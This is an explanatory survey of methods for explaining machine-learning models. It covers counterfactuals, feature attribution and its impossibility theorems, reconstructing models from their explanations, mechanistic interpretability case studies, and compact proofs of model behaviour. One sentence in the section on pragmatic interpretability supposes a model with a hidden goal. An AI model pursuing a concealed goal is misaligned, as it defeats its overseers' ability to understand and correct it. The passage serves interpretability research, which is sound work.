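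Advice can also fail because a change that helps at first may hurt if taken further. A lender's model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant could wait too long. The lender may also retrain its model before she applies again. Wachter and colleagues have suggested treating the explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended change gets the loan even if the model has changed since.

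For the other problems, they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals and considering which features people can change. Other researchers have proposed tools for trying out changes, or asking applicants which changes they would rule out. Barocas and colleagues think these are improvements, but a lender would need to know a lot about an applicant's life to give advice that really suited them, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. A lender that chooses which explanation to give can also choose one that serves its own interests. For example, it might explain how to qualify for a high-interest loan without mentioning that a cheaper one is possible. Barocas and colleagues want lenders to disclose how they generate explanations, and think a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests is worth exploring.

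Most of these objections are about whether a counterfactual is good advice, not whether it is true of the model. Someone who wants to understand the model may learn most from a change that nobody can make. For example, if changing only an applicant's race would have changed the decision, that fact is very important for understanding the model, though useless as advice. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations that focus on easy changes might hide that a decision depended on race. An explainer therefore has to decide whether to advise the applicant or describe the model before choosing the best counterfactual.

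### Giving each feature a score

Feature attribution assigns each input feature a number meant to show how much it contributed to the output. The simplest version is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the input with a baseline instead. The baseline is often the training data for SHAP and an all-zero input for Integrated Gradients.

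Both methods are complete, which means that the attributions φ for the p features add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline:

φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_p = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

They are also linear. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole model.

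These reasonable-sounding properties don't guarantee that the attributions show what would happen if a feature changed. For example, the robot's network outputs 1 at b = 9 and d = 0, and 0 at the baseline of b = 0 and d = 0. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual state and credits each feature with the changes in output it causes along the way. The output falls by 8 as the battery goes from 0 to 8, and rises by 9 as the battery goes from 8 to 9, so the battery's attribution is 1. The distance stays at 0, so its attribution is 0.

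These attributions add up to 1, as completeness requires. Distance has an attribution of 0, but it still affects the output, because moving the charger one step away sends the robot back to work. The gradient for distance at this state is −9, which correctly shows that a greater distance lowers the output.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method. They imagine a user who wants to choose between two descriptions of how a model responds when one feature changes by up to δ, such as that its output rises as the feature increases or that it falls. She sees only the attributions, and may use any procedure to reach a conclusion.

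Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the first description when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when that is true. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that fit the description. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and flips a coin will recognise rising and falling models half the time each, which is as good as the theorem allows. A user who recognises falling models at least 80 per cent of the time will recognise some rising models at most 20 per cent of the time.

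Besides completeness and linearity, the theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in either of the two ways within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size easily satisfy the second assumption.

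The proof is simple for a model that uses only an applicant's income. By completeness, the attribution for income is the model's output at her actual income minus its average output over the baseline. The baseline includes incomes far from hers, and changing the model's outputs there changes the average without affecting its outputs near her income. So a model's behaviour near her income is compatible with any attribution. For example, two models could both give her income an attribution of 2, even though earning slightly more would raise her score under one and lower it under the other. She cannot tell from the attribution which model she is facing. By linearity, the same argument works for models that take other inputs as well.

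Attributions can still be accurate despite this result. They correctly show how a linear model responds, and for small enough changes the gradient does the same for any model that has one. A defender of SHAP could also say that training rarely produces the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in two ways, first with a family of very simple curves, axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random. Even there, using the sign of a complete and linear attribution to tell whether the output was rising or falling gave the wrong answer more than a quarter of the time.

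They then trained networks on eight standard datasets and tested how well attribution methods could identify whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better. On images, no method reliably beat guessing. However, the image tests used single pixels, while people usually look at whole highlighted areas, so the image results may not apply to ordinary use and are weaker evidence than the tabular results.

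Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model on many changed inputs. Suppose the output can't change faster than the input does, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by 1 per cent. By their formula, five random trials will detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and will never give a false positive. Testing ten features that may vary together takes about 20,000 trials, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of features.

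A counterfactual explanation is the result of one successful trial of this kind. It covers much less than a full set of attributions seems to, but the user can rely on it because somebody ran the model on the input it describes.

### When explanations add up to the model

Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender who gives people many explanations, or a tool for exploring them, may reveal its whole model. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, prove a version of this for explanations that are gradients. The easiest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its gradient at every input is the list of weights, so one explanation reveals the entire model.

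Their main theorem is about networks with one middle layer of h units:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i max(A_i · x, 0)

Here A_i is the list of weights going into unit i, and w_i is the weight on its output. Each unit is off for inputs on one side of a flat boundary and on for inputs on the other. The gradient stays the same until the input crosses a unit's boundary, and then changes by that unit's contribution, w_iA_i or its negative. Someone can therefore recover the units one by one by finding where the gradient changes along a line through the space of inputs, and then determine the signs from the model's outputs at a few more points.

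Milli and colleagues prove that someone who queries a network with h hidden units, and receives an output and a gradient each time, can with high probability recover a network that gives the same output on every input. A number of queries roughly proportional to h log h is enough, however many features the input has. Someone who saw only outputs would need more queries for inputs with more features. The proof requires that no unit's incoming weights are a combination of the other units' weights, and they left open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

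The robot's network doesn't fit this formula exactly, but the same idea works. The gradient is −1 for battery and 1 for distance where the second unit is off, and 9 and −9 where it is on. The difference, 10 and −10, is ten times the second unit's weights. But someone who collected gradients only where the unit is off would recover the rule "charge when b ≤ d" and have no reason to suspect that the network does anything else.

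Counterfactuals also reveal a model gradually. Under Euclidean distance, the line from an input to its nearest counterfactual meets the boundary between the two outcomes at a right angle, provided that the boundary is smooth there. Each counterfactual therefore shows where a piece of the boundary is and which way it faces. If the inputs with one outcome form a convex region, the tangent planes at these points enclose the region more tightly as counterfactuals are added. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives an exact relationship between the number of counterfactuals and the expected error of the reconstruction in this case. It also gives probabilistic guarantees for ReLU networks, and approximate guarantees for a wider class of models and for counterfactuals that aren't the nearest.

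A single counterfactual therefore gives its user something quite different from what a complete set gives. The owner who is told that the robot would have kept working with a battery level of 6 knows one thing that made a difference at b = 3 and d = 5, but can predict the robot's action with certainty in only 14 states. She seems to understand something about that decision without being able to reproduce the policy. A defender of the reproduction requirement can reply that she understands one decision but not the robot's behaviour, since she couldn't rule out that the robot ignores distance.

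Two complete answers from Elashkin and Grumberg's method would be enough to reproduce everything the robot does. Together, a search from b = 3 and d = 5 and another from any state in which the robot works would cover all 100 states. If the owner plotted the results on a grid, she would see a diagonal edge with a single isolated square in the corner, and would probably work out both the comparison and the quirk. The network that Milli and colleagues' procedure recovers also reproduces everything the original does, but if the original had a thousand units, the owner would have a second network she can't read.

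## Reverse-engineering the algorithm inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to make a network easier to understand by working out what each unit does and how the units combine. *Zoom In*, one of the articles that started the field, describes a network as a set of features connected by weights. A feature is a direction in a layer's activations, either a single neuron or a combination of several, that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a curve in an image. A circuit consists of some features and the weights between them. A researcher who can name the features in a circuit and explain each weight's sign and size should be able to write a similar circuit herself. In a few cases researchers have done this, or come close.

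### Curve detectors built by hand

InceptionV1 is a network that classifies photographs. Ten neurons in one of its layers respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* treats them as a good test of whether neurons have meanings, because curves are easy to draw for experiments and only slightly more complicated than edges, which most researchers agree the earliest layers detect. The team hoped that meaningful neurons with meaningful connections would make it possible to reverse-engineer whole networks, though they knew that some neurons had no clear meaning.

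In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out from the weights how the network builds these neurons. The first layer detects small patches of light and dark stripes. Later layers join these into short lines, and then into longer lines and gentle curves. A curve neuron has positive weights from neurons that detect lines along its arc, so it responds most when lines appear at those angles and positions. The whole circuit has around 50,000 weights, but many of its neurons are rotated copies of each other, so someone who understands how the network detects one orientation also understands the others. This reduces the amount to learn by a factor of about 50.

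To check their account, the researchers rebuilt the circuit from scratch. One of them wrote a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, following the account without looking at the original weights. They then showed the original and rebuilt curve neurons the same drawn curves, with many different radii and orientations, and the two sets responded in approximately the same way.

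This is rebuilding in the full sense, since a person chose each group of weights for a reason. The match was not perfect, because the artificial neurons handled colours and textures less well, which matter in photographs but not in line drawings. The circuit makes up only about one per cent of InceptionV1, and nobody has written the rest by hand.

Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve neurons they studied fairly well, but those neurons weren't all the network used to detect curves. Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Gorton found more curve detectors that filled gaps in the original family, and showed that some neurons that had seemed meaningless helped to represent meaningful features.

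### How a network adds on a circle

Researchers have come closer to a complete account of a much smaller network that does arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so the answer starts again from 0 whenever it reaches 113. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly learned to answer these perfectly but still got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to answer nearly all the others correctly too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

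*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a transition from rote memorisation to principled understanding on the network's part. Even if that's right, the people who trained the network still had to find out what principle it had learned. Nanda and colleagues concluded from its weights and activations that it works in three steps:

1. It represents each number as a point on a circle, by storing the cosine and sine of an angle.
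2. It combines these to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together.
3. It gives each possible answer a score, which is highest for the answer whose own angle matches the total.

An ordinary clock face is enough to show how this works. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, use the example of a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. Two identities from school trigonometry give the second step:

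cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, the position of 1. In the third step, the network scores each answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the total. The score is 1 for one o'clock, 0.87 for two o'clock and −1 for seven o'clock, so the network would answer 1.

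With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbouring answers get almost the same score. The network solves this by using five circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each. On the first, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of the way round, and on the others 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113. On the first circle, an answer eight too high scores 0.998, hardly less than the right answer's 1. But if all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

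Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network and measuring its loss, which is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3 per cent and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores seriously harmed its performance, but keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. They also identified ten directions in the neurons' activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, that should contain everything the network uses. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while deleting them raised it from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

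An idealisation needs checks like these tests. The parts left out of the account made the network perform slightly worse, so the account describes a cleaner mechanism than the network's own.

Anyone who knows that the network adds modulo 113 can work out its answers with pencil and paper, including for pairs it never saw in training, without knowing the trigonometry. The trigonometric account helps answer other questions, such as what deleting a frequency will do. Nanda and colleagues also used this account to study training, by measuring how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies and how badly they did without them. They found that the circular method had been developing since about pass 1,400, thousands of passes before the network's answers improved. The sudden improvement came while the network was getting rid of what it had memorised.

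Other researchers have since explained grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a more efficient one that generalises. According to Barez and colleagues, this explanation predicted two effects that experiments then confirmed. In one, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data. Predicting these effects is good evidence of understanding, because nobody had seen them before. But Nanda and colleagues couldn't say in advance when a network would switch from memorising to generalising, and their analysis of one tiny network took a lot of manual work.

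### The same sums by a different method

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some didn't use the clock method, although they got every answer right. The method requires multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that determines how much it draws on each part of its input. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the networks tended to use a different method.

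The researchers call the alternative the pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies inside the circle, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. The pair 6 and 7 also adds up to 1, and its halfway point is on the same line through the centre, but on the other side and much further out. The halfway point of every pair that adds up to 1 falls on this line. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which of several thin slices, like slices of pizza, contains the halfway point.

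The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock algorithm doesn't. If two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, the halfway point is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice. The algorithm's scores should therefore separate the right answer from the others less clearly when the numbers are far apart on the circle, and Zhong and colleagues found that they do. A formula based on the pizza algorithm accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores on a single circle, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. The network was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

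The researchers could push networks from one algorithm to the other by adjusting how freely the attention could vary, and some networks appeared to mix the two. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged their numbers in circles, and among deeper networks the share was about one in ten. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

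People who can reproduce all of a network's answers may therefore be wrong about how it computes them. Ordinary training produced the variety of algorithms here, whereas the robot's two networks were invented.

How different the methods are is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these networks all carry out one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from partial information about it. Each circle gives a rough clue to the answer, and the network combines the clues. Both this account and Zhong and colleagues' might well be true, just as a decimal and a binary cash register both add but do so differently. The abstract account could satisfy someone who wants to know why the networks get the right answer, but they would need to know about the clock and pizza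 methods to predict which pairs a damaged network will get wrong.

### Scoring a partial account

Researchers mostly describe circuits that are small parts of much larger networks, so they need to measure how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. They usually do this by ablation, which means switching off parts of the network. They can switch off the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, or switch off everything else to see whether the behaviour remains.

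Activation patching is a more precise version. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe it as three runs of the model. The first uses a normal input, and the researcher saves the activations. The second uses an altered input that leads to a different output. The third uses the altered input again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the first run. If this brings back the original output, the activation probably matters. One can express the result as a share:

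restoration = (patched output − altered output) ÷ (normal output − altered output)

Suppose the robot's normal input is b = 3 and d = 5, for which the network outputs 2 and the robot charges. Raising the battery to 8 changes the output to −3, and the robot works. If we put back the first unit's saved value, the output returns to 2, a restoration of 100 per cent. Putting back the second unit's value instead has no effect. The results are different if the normal input is b = 9 and d = 0 and the altered input moves the charger one step away. The second unit then restores 111 per cent of the output, and the first restores −11 per cent. A researcher who tried only one of these pairs would be wrong about one of the units.

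The choice of inputs also matters for ablation. If someone deletes the robot's second unit, the rest of the network scores almost perfectly when every state counts equally, but close to zero on the decisions of the robot that got stuck at its charger.

Researchers also have to choose what replaces the parts they remove, such as zeros, averages, or values from another input. Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that scores for circuits in language models were highly sensitive to apparently minor choices of this kind. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), researchers kept only a circuit they had found in an image model and switched off everything else. The circuit did about as badly as a random one of the same size. They then restored the most active features outside it, a few at a time. With 3 per cent of these restored, the circuit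 recovered half of the original output, and with 4 per cent it recovered 98 per cent. A random circuit never recovered, however much they restored around it. So the circuit contained something important, but its score ranged from 0 to 98 per cent depending on how many outside features were restored. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka add that changing the output by intervening on a component doesn't establish what the component does.

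Causal scrubbing, a method that researchers at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation of what a network's components do. The researcher states which differences between inputs are irrelevant under the explanation, then swaps activations between inputs that differ only in those ways. If the explanation is right, the model should behave as before.

Suppose someone claims that the robot's first unit indicates only whether b ≤ d, and that the second unit doesn't matter. To test this by scrubbing, we replace the first unit's value with its value in a random state on the same side of the comparison, and the second unit's with its value in any random state. The robot still takes its original action 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50.7 per cent when both values come from any random state. The claim recovers 97 per cent of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. The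 same test on "charge when b ≤ 4" recovers only 24 per cent, even though that rule predicts 74 of the robot's 100 actions. Scrubbing is stricter than fidelity because a rule scores badly if the network doesn't work the way the rule describes.

However, this swapping test is less strict when the claim is less detailed. If someone claims only that the middle layer as a whole indicates whether b ≤ d, we would test the claim by swapping both units together, and the robot would take its original action 98 per cent of the time. But the hundred-unit network, which never compares battery with distance, would get the same score. The middle layer determines the output in both networks, so swapping the whole layer is just another way of comparing outputs.

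### Many circuits that pass

More than one explanation may pass even strict tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of some networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two middle layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

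Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logical operations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then started with algorithms and looked for them in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly. In each of these, changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons.

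Increasing the middle layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but still left many, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

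Some of this variety is less troubling than it sounds. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and a network that runs an algorithm in two places has two circuits for it. Small networks with simple tasks also leave a lot of room for coincidence, and the researchers accept that larger models might behave differently. But two algorithms with different steps can't both be the one the network carries out, at least if there is a fact about which it is. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. It didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and it would be strange to reject an algorithm because it needs one more neuron than its rival.

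Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation might not need to be unique. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which refer to different quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody thinks this means physicists don't understand motion. Any explanation that lets someone predict or control a network may be good enough if that is all she wants to do. She needs to be more careful if she wants to know what the network will do when its inputs change or somebody retrains it, since explanations that agree today could then make different predictions.

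### Replacement models and their errors

Large language models are too big to search in this way, and many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's researchers try to get around these problems with a replacement model. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate much of the original's computation using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

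*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses a well-known example in which researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph suggested that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To test this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

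A replacement model is a surrogate, so the usual question is how faithfully it reproduces the original's behaviour. In their 2025 paper on circuit tracing, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their best replacement for a small language model chose the same next word as the original for about half of a varied set of prompts. This is low for a model meant to explain the original, though even that much agreement is hard to achieve with features people can interpret.

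To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore run the original model, record the difference between its result and the transcoder's at each layer, and add this difference back in as an error term. They also copy the original's attention pattern, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. With these additions, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

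The robot example shows why this kind of agreement is such weak evidence. Suppose our replacement for the robot's network computes only d − b. At b = 9 and d = 0 it gives −9, whereas the network gives 1. If we add an error term of 10, the replacement also gives 1, and the robot charges. But the 10 is just the amount by which we were wrong, and we can't learn from it that there is a second unit or what activates it. We could do the same with any replacement, however bad. If we had guessed that the output was always 0, the error terms would equal the network's entire output. So the exact match doesn't count in favour of the explanation, and we have to judge it by how much of the output passes through the labelled features. The error terms do at least show how much is missing.

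The Dallas experiment provides better evidence, because the word "Sacramento" came from the original model. Šekrst and Geld point out that a replacement that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that don't occur. They don't think this removes the problem entirely, since the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder. They also stress that each graph takes a lot of human work, while the model answers an enormous number of prompts. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried.

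### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The networks discussed so far give answers, whereas a policy has to choose a sequence of actions. The most detailed attempt to reverse-engineer a policy concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve, and planning ahead helps. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play by trial and error. They didn't build in a planning method, but the network solved more puzzles when it had a few extra steps to compute before its first move.

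In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside a network of this kind. They used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed a map of what the network was going to do. A probe can pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also changed the activations to represent a different route, and the network then tended to follow it.

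Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues, also in 2025, examined the weights of a similar network to see where the plans came from. They found a recognisable method of search, which nobody had programmed. Part of the network's memory consists of grids with one number for each square, and some of these grids stand for directions. A high number for a square in the "right" grid means that a box there will be pushed to the right. The weights between grids spread high numbers from one square to the next, so a path grows a step at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can develop.

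An earlier study by Taufeeque's group explained why the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle. The network's plan improves over the first few steps, so circling gives it more time to compute before it does anything it can't undo. Someone who saw only its moves could easily take the circling for a fault.

These researchers can identify the network's plan and change it, but they have to run the network because they read the plan from its activations. That doesn't satisfy the reproduction requirement. Someone who has read their account could predict, without running the network, that it will abandon a path that leads into a wall, and perhaps that it will hesitate over a hard puzzle. To predict every move, she would have to do the network's calculations herself. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as partial. A programmer could use their account to write a Sokoban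 player that searches in the same style, but she couldn't expect it to make the same mistakes.

### Complete accounts or useful ones

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain whole networks. Neel Nanda, who did most of the work on modular addition, now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced that it was moving away from complete reverse-engineering towards what it called pragmatic interpretability. It wanted to start from a practical problem, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal, and judge the result by whether it solved the problem. It would try the simplest method first, and would question a model rather than trace its circuits if both worked equally well.

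Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious aim in the same month. He argued that understanding a mechanism should let people predict how a model will behave in untested situations, where simpler methods are most likely to fail. OpenAI's work on sparse circuits takes this approach. If most of a model's weights are zero, the circuit for a simple task can be small enough to explain in full, as with the few connections that match quotation marks. But such models are expensive to train and much less capable than the best ordinary ones, so it isn't clear how much this will help explain the models people use.

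The evidence so far favours the pragmatists on feasibility. Researchers have given nearly complete accounts of networks that do modular addition and of some small circuits, but not of anything like a modern language model. Even in the best cases, they found missing curve detectors, networks that add in unfamiliar ways, and large numbers of rival explanations. The pragmatists' standard is easier to meet and to check, since a method either finds the hidden goal or doesn't. It also fits Méloux and colleagues' suggestion that people should say what an explanation is for before asking whether it is correct.

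Partial accounts are weaker when someone needs to know that a model will never do a certain thing. To get the robot working again, a researcher can patch the second unit at b = 9 and d = 0, find that it is responsible, and delete it without knowing what the first unit does. An inspector who has to certify that the robot never charges without need can't rely on that finding, because a third unit that nobody has looked for might also make it do so. She needs either an account of everything in the network that could make the robot charge, or a proof that covers the parts she can't explain.

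## Proving or estimating overall behaviour without running every case

An inspector may want to know a single fact about a whole policy, such as how many of the robot's 100 states make it charge. She could run the network in every state and count, or she could use the rule that the robot charges when b ≤ d. At each distance d, the d + 1 battery levels from 0 to d satisfy this rule. Over the ten distances, that gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 10 × 11 / 2 = 55 states, and the quirk adds one more, for a total of 56. She couldn't work out from the total alone what the robot does at b = 3 and d = 5, so knowing a fact about overall behaviour is different from being able to simulate the policy.

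She can also prove a lower limit on the number of states in which the robot charges before she understands the whole network. The output is d − b plus ten times the second unit's value, which is never negative, so the robot must charge whenever d − b is zero or more. That covers 55 states. An upper limit is harder to prove. If she knows only that the second unit's value lies between 0 and 1, she has to allow for it being 1 everywhere, which would add 10 to every output and make the robot charge in all 100 states. Once she works out that the unit is on only when b exceeds d by more than 8, the upper limit falls to 56.

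### Short proofs and long ones

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote proofs of this kind about small transformers. They trained 151 models, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92 per cent of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

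Each model attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets roughly 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. Even if the sequence is 40, 39, 39, 39, about 53 per cent of the attention goes to the 40, so the model should still output 40.

Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the calculation takes, and its tightness by how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real one. They tried 102 strategies, of which these are typical:

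| How the proof treats the inputs | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every sequence | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also groups small numbers together and assumes the worst of each group | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for combining parts of the model | About 2 million | 34.9% |

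The brute-force proof in the top row gives a perfectly tight bound and needs no insight into how the model works. Someone could complete it without knowing that the model uses attention.

The 95.3 per cent proof uses a little of the mechanism, namely the way attention averages over numbers. Because of this averaging, if the model answers correctly when 40 and 23 appear with only 5s, and also when they appear with only 17s, it must answer correctly on the sequence 5, 17, 40, 23. The proof therefore doesn't have to check most sequences, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million.

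The 70.2 per cent proof also relies on attention growing with a number's size. Numbers well below the largest get very little attention, so the prover doesn't check them one by one. She assumes that the model copies whichever of them would push it furthest towards a wrong answer. If the model would still answer correctly, she counts all the sequences in the group as correct. Otherwise she counts them all as wrong, including many that the model gets right.

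Much of the looseness in the guarantee comes from finding the worst case for each part of the model separately, and a trick that avoids this raises the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent. Suppose one part adds y to the right answer's score and another subtracts y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The two cancel out, but a prover who treats them separately will take y to be 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and allow for a loss of 10 that could never happen. If she knows that both parts depend mainly on y, she can combine them before looking for the worst case.

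Researchers who test circuits usually replace the parts they can't explain with zeros or averages. A proof in effect replaces them with whatever values would make the model do worst, so anything the prover doesn't understand weakens the guarantee. Gross and colleagues found evidence that better understanding goes with tighter guarantees. Many of their short proofs treat a model's attention as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number. The guarantees tended to be tighter for models where this was closer to the truth, even when the proofs were equally long.

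They also counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model fully if the structure assumed in the proof were correct. The brute-force proof leaves about a billion, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each sequence. The 95.3 per cent proof leaves about 16,000, and the shorter ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000.

Unlike fidelity, proof length depends on how a model works as well as on what it does. The robot's two-unit network allows the short argument about d − b. For the hundred-unit network, proving how often the robot charges would require checking every unit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on its accuracy and simplicity.

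When people can do a task themselves, a guarantee of the model's accuracy also guarantees how well they can predict its answers. Anyone can find the largest of four numbers, so "the model will name the largest" can serve as a surrogate for the model, and the proof establishes that its fidelity is at least 95.3 per cent. But the proof doesn't show where the surrogate fails. It allows for up to about 790,000 wrong answers, although the average model gives only about 13,000.

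### Why noise makes short proofs loose

Besides a single pattern, the models' attention includes many small irregularities that seem to have no purpose. Each comes from multiplying several weight matrices, and the irregularities in one matrix mostly don't line up with those in the next. Gross and colleagues could confirm this by multiplying the matrices out, but that takes a lot of arithmetic. When they instead simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst possible combination of errors, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

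They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. If so, the problem will get worse in larger networks, where errors pass through more layers. Their own models had one layer and a toy task, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into how the models work. So far, proofs have drawn on people's understanding of the mechanism more than they have added to it.

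### Estimates that assume no hidden structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, has concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC points out in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that proving something has no structure is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious estimate because nobody has found a pattern in the digits.

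ARC calls such an estimate a heuristic explanation. It accounts for the structure people have found, assumes there is no more, and changes if someone finds more. Researchers who study circuits already reason this way when they conclude that an early curve neuron drives a later one, without first proving that no other neuron cancels its effect. An engineer who hasn't noticed the robot's quirk reasons the same way when she estimates that it charges in 55 states, and her estimate is off by one. ARC's heuristic estimate for the transformers that pick the largest number came much closer to the true accuracy than any of the short proofs had.

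This approach also suits computationally irreducible systems such as Rule 30, where we can reasonably guess that about half the cells in the middle column are black.

A heuristic estimate could be right by luck, so ARC proposes a way to judge the explanation behind it, called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

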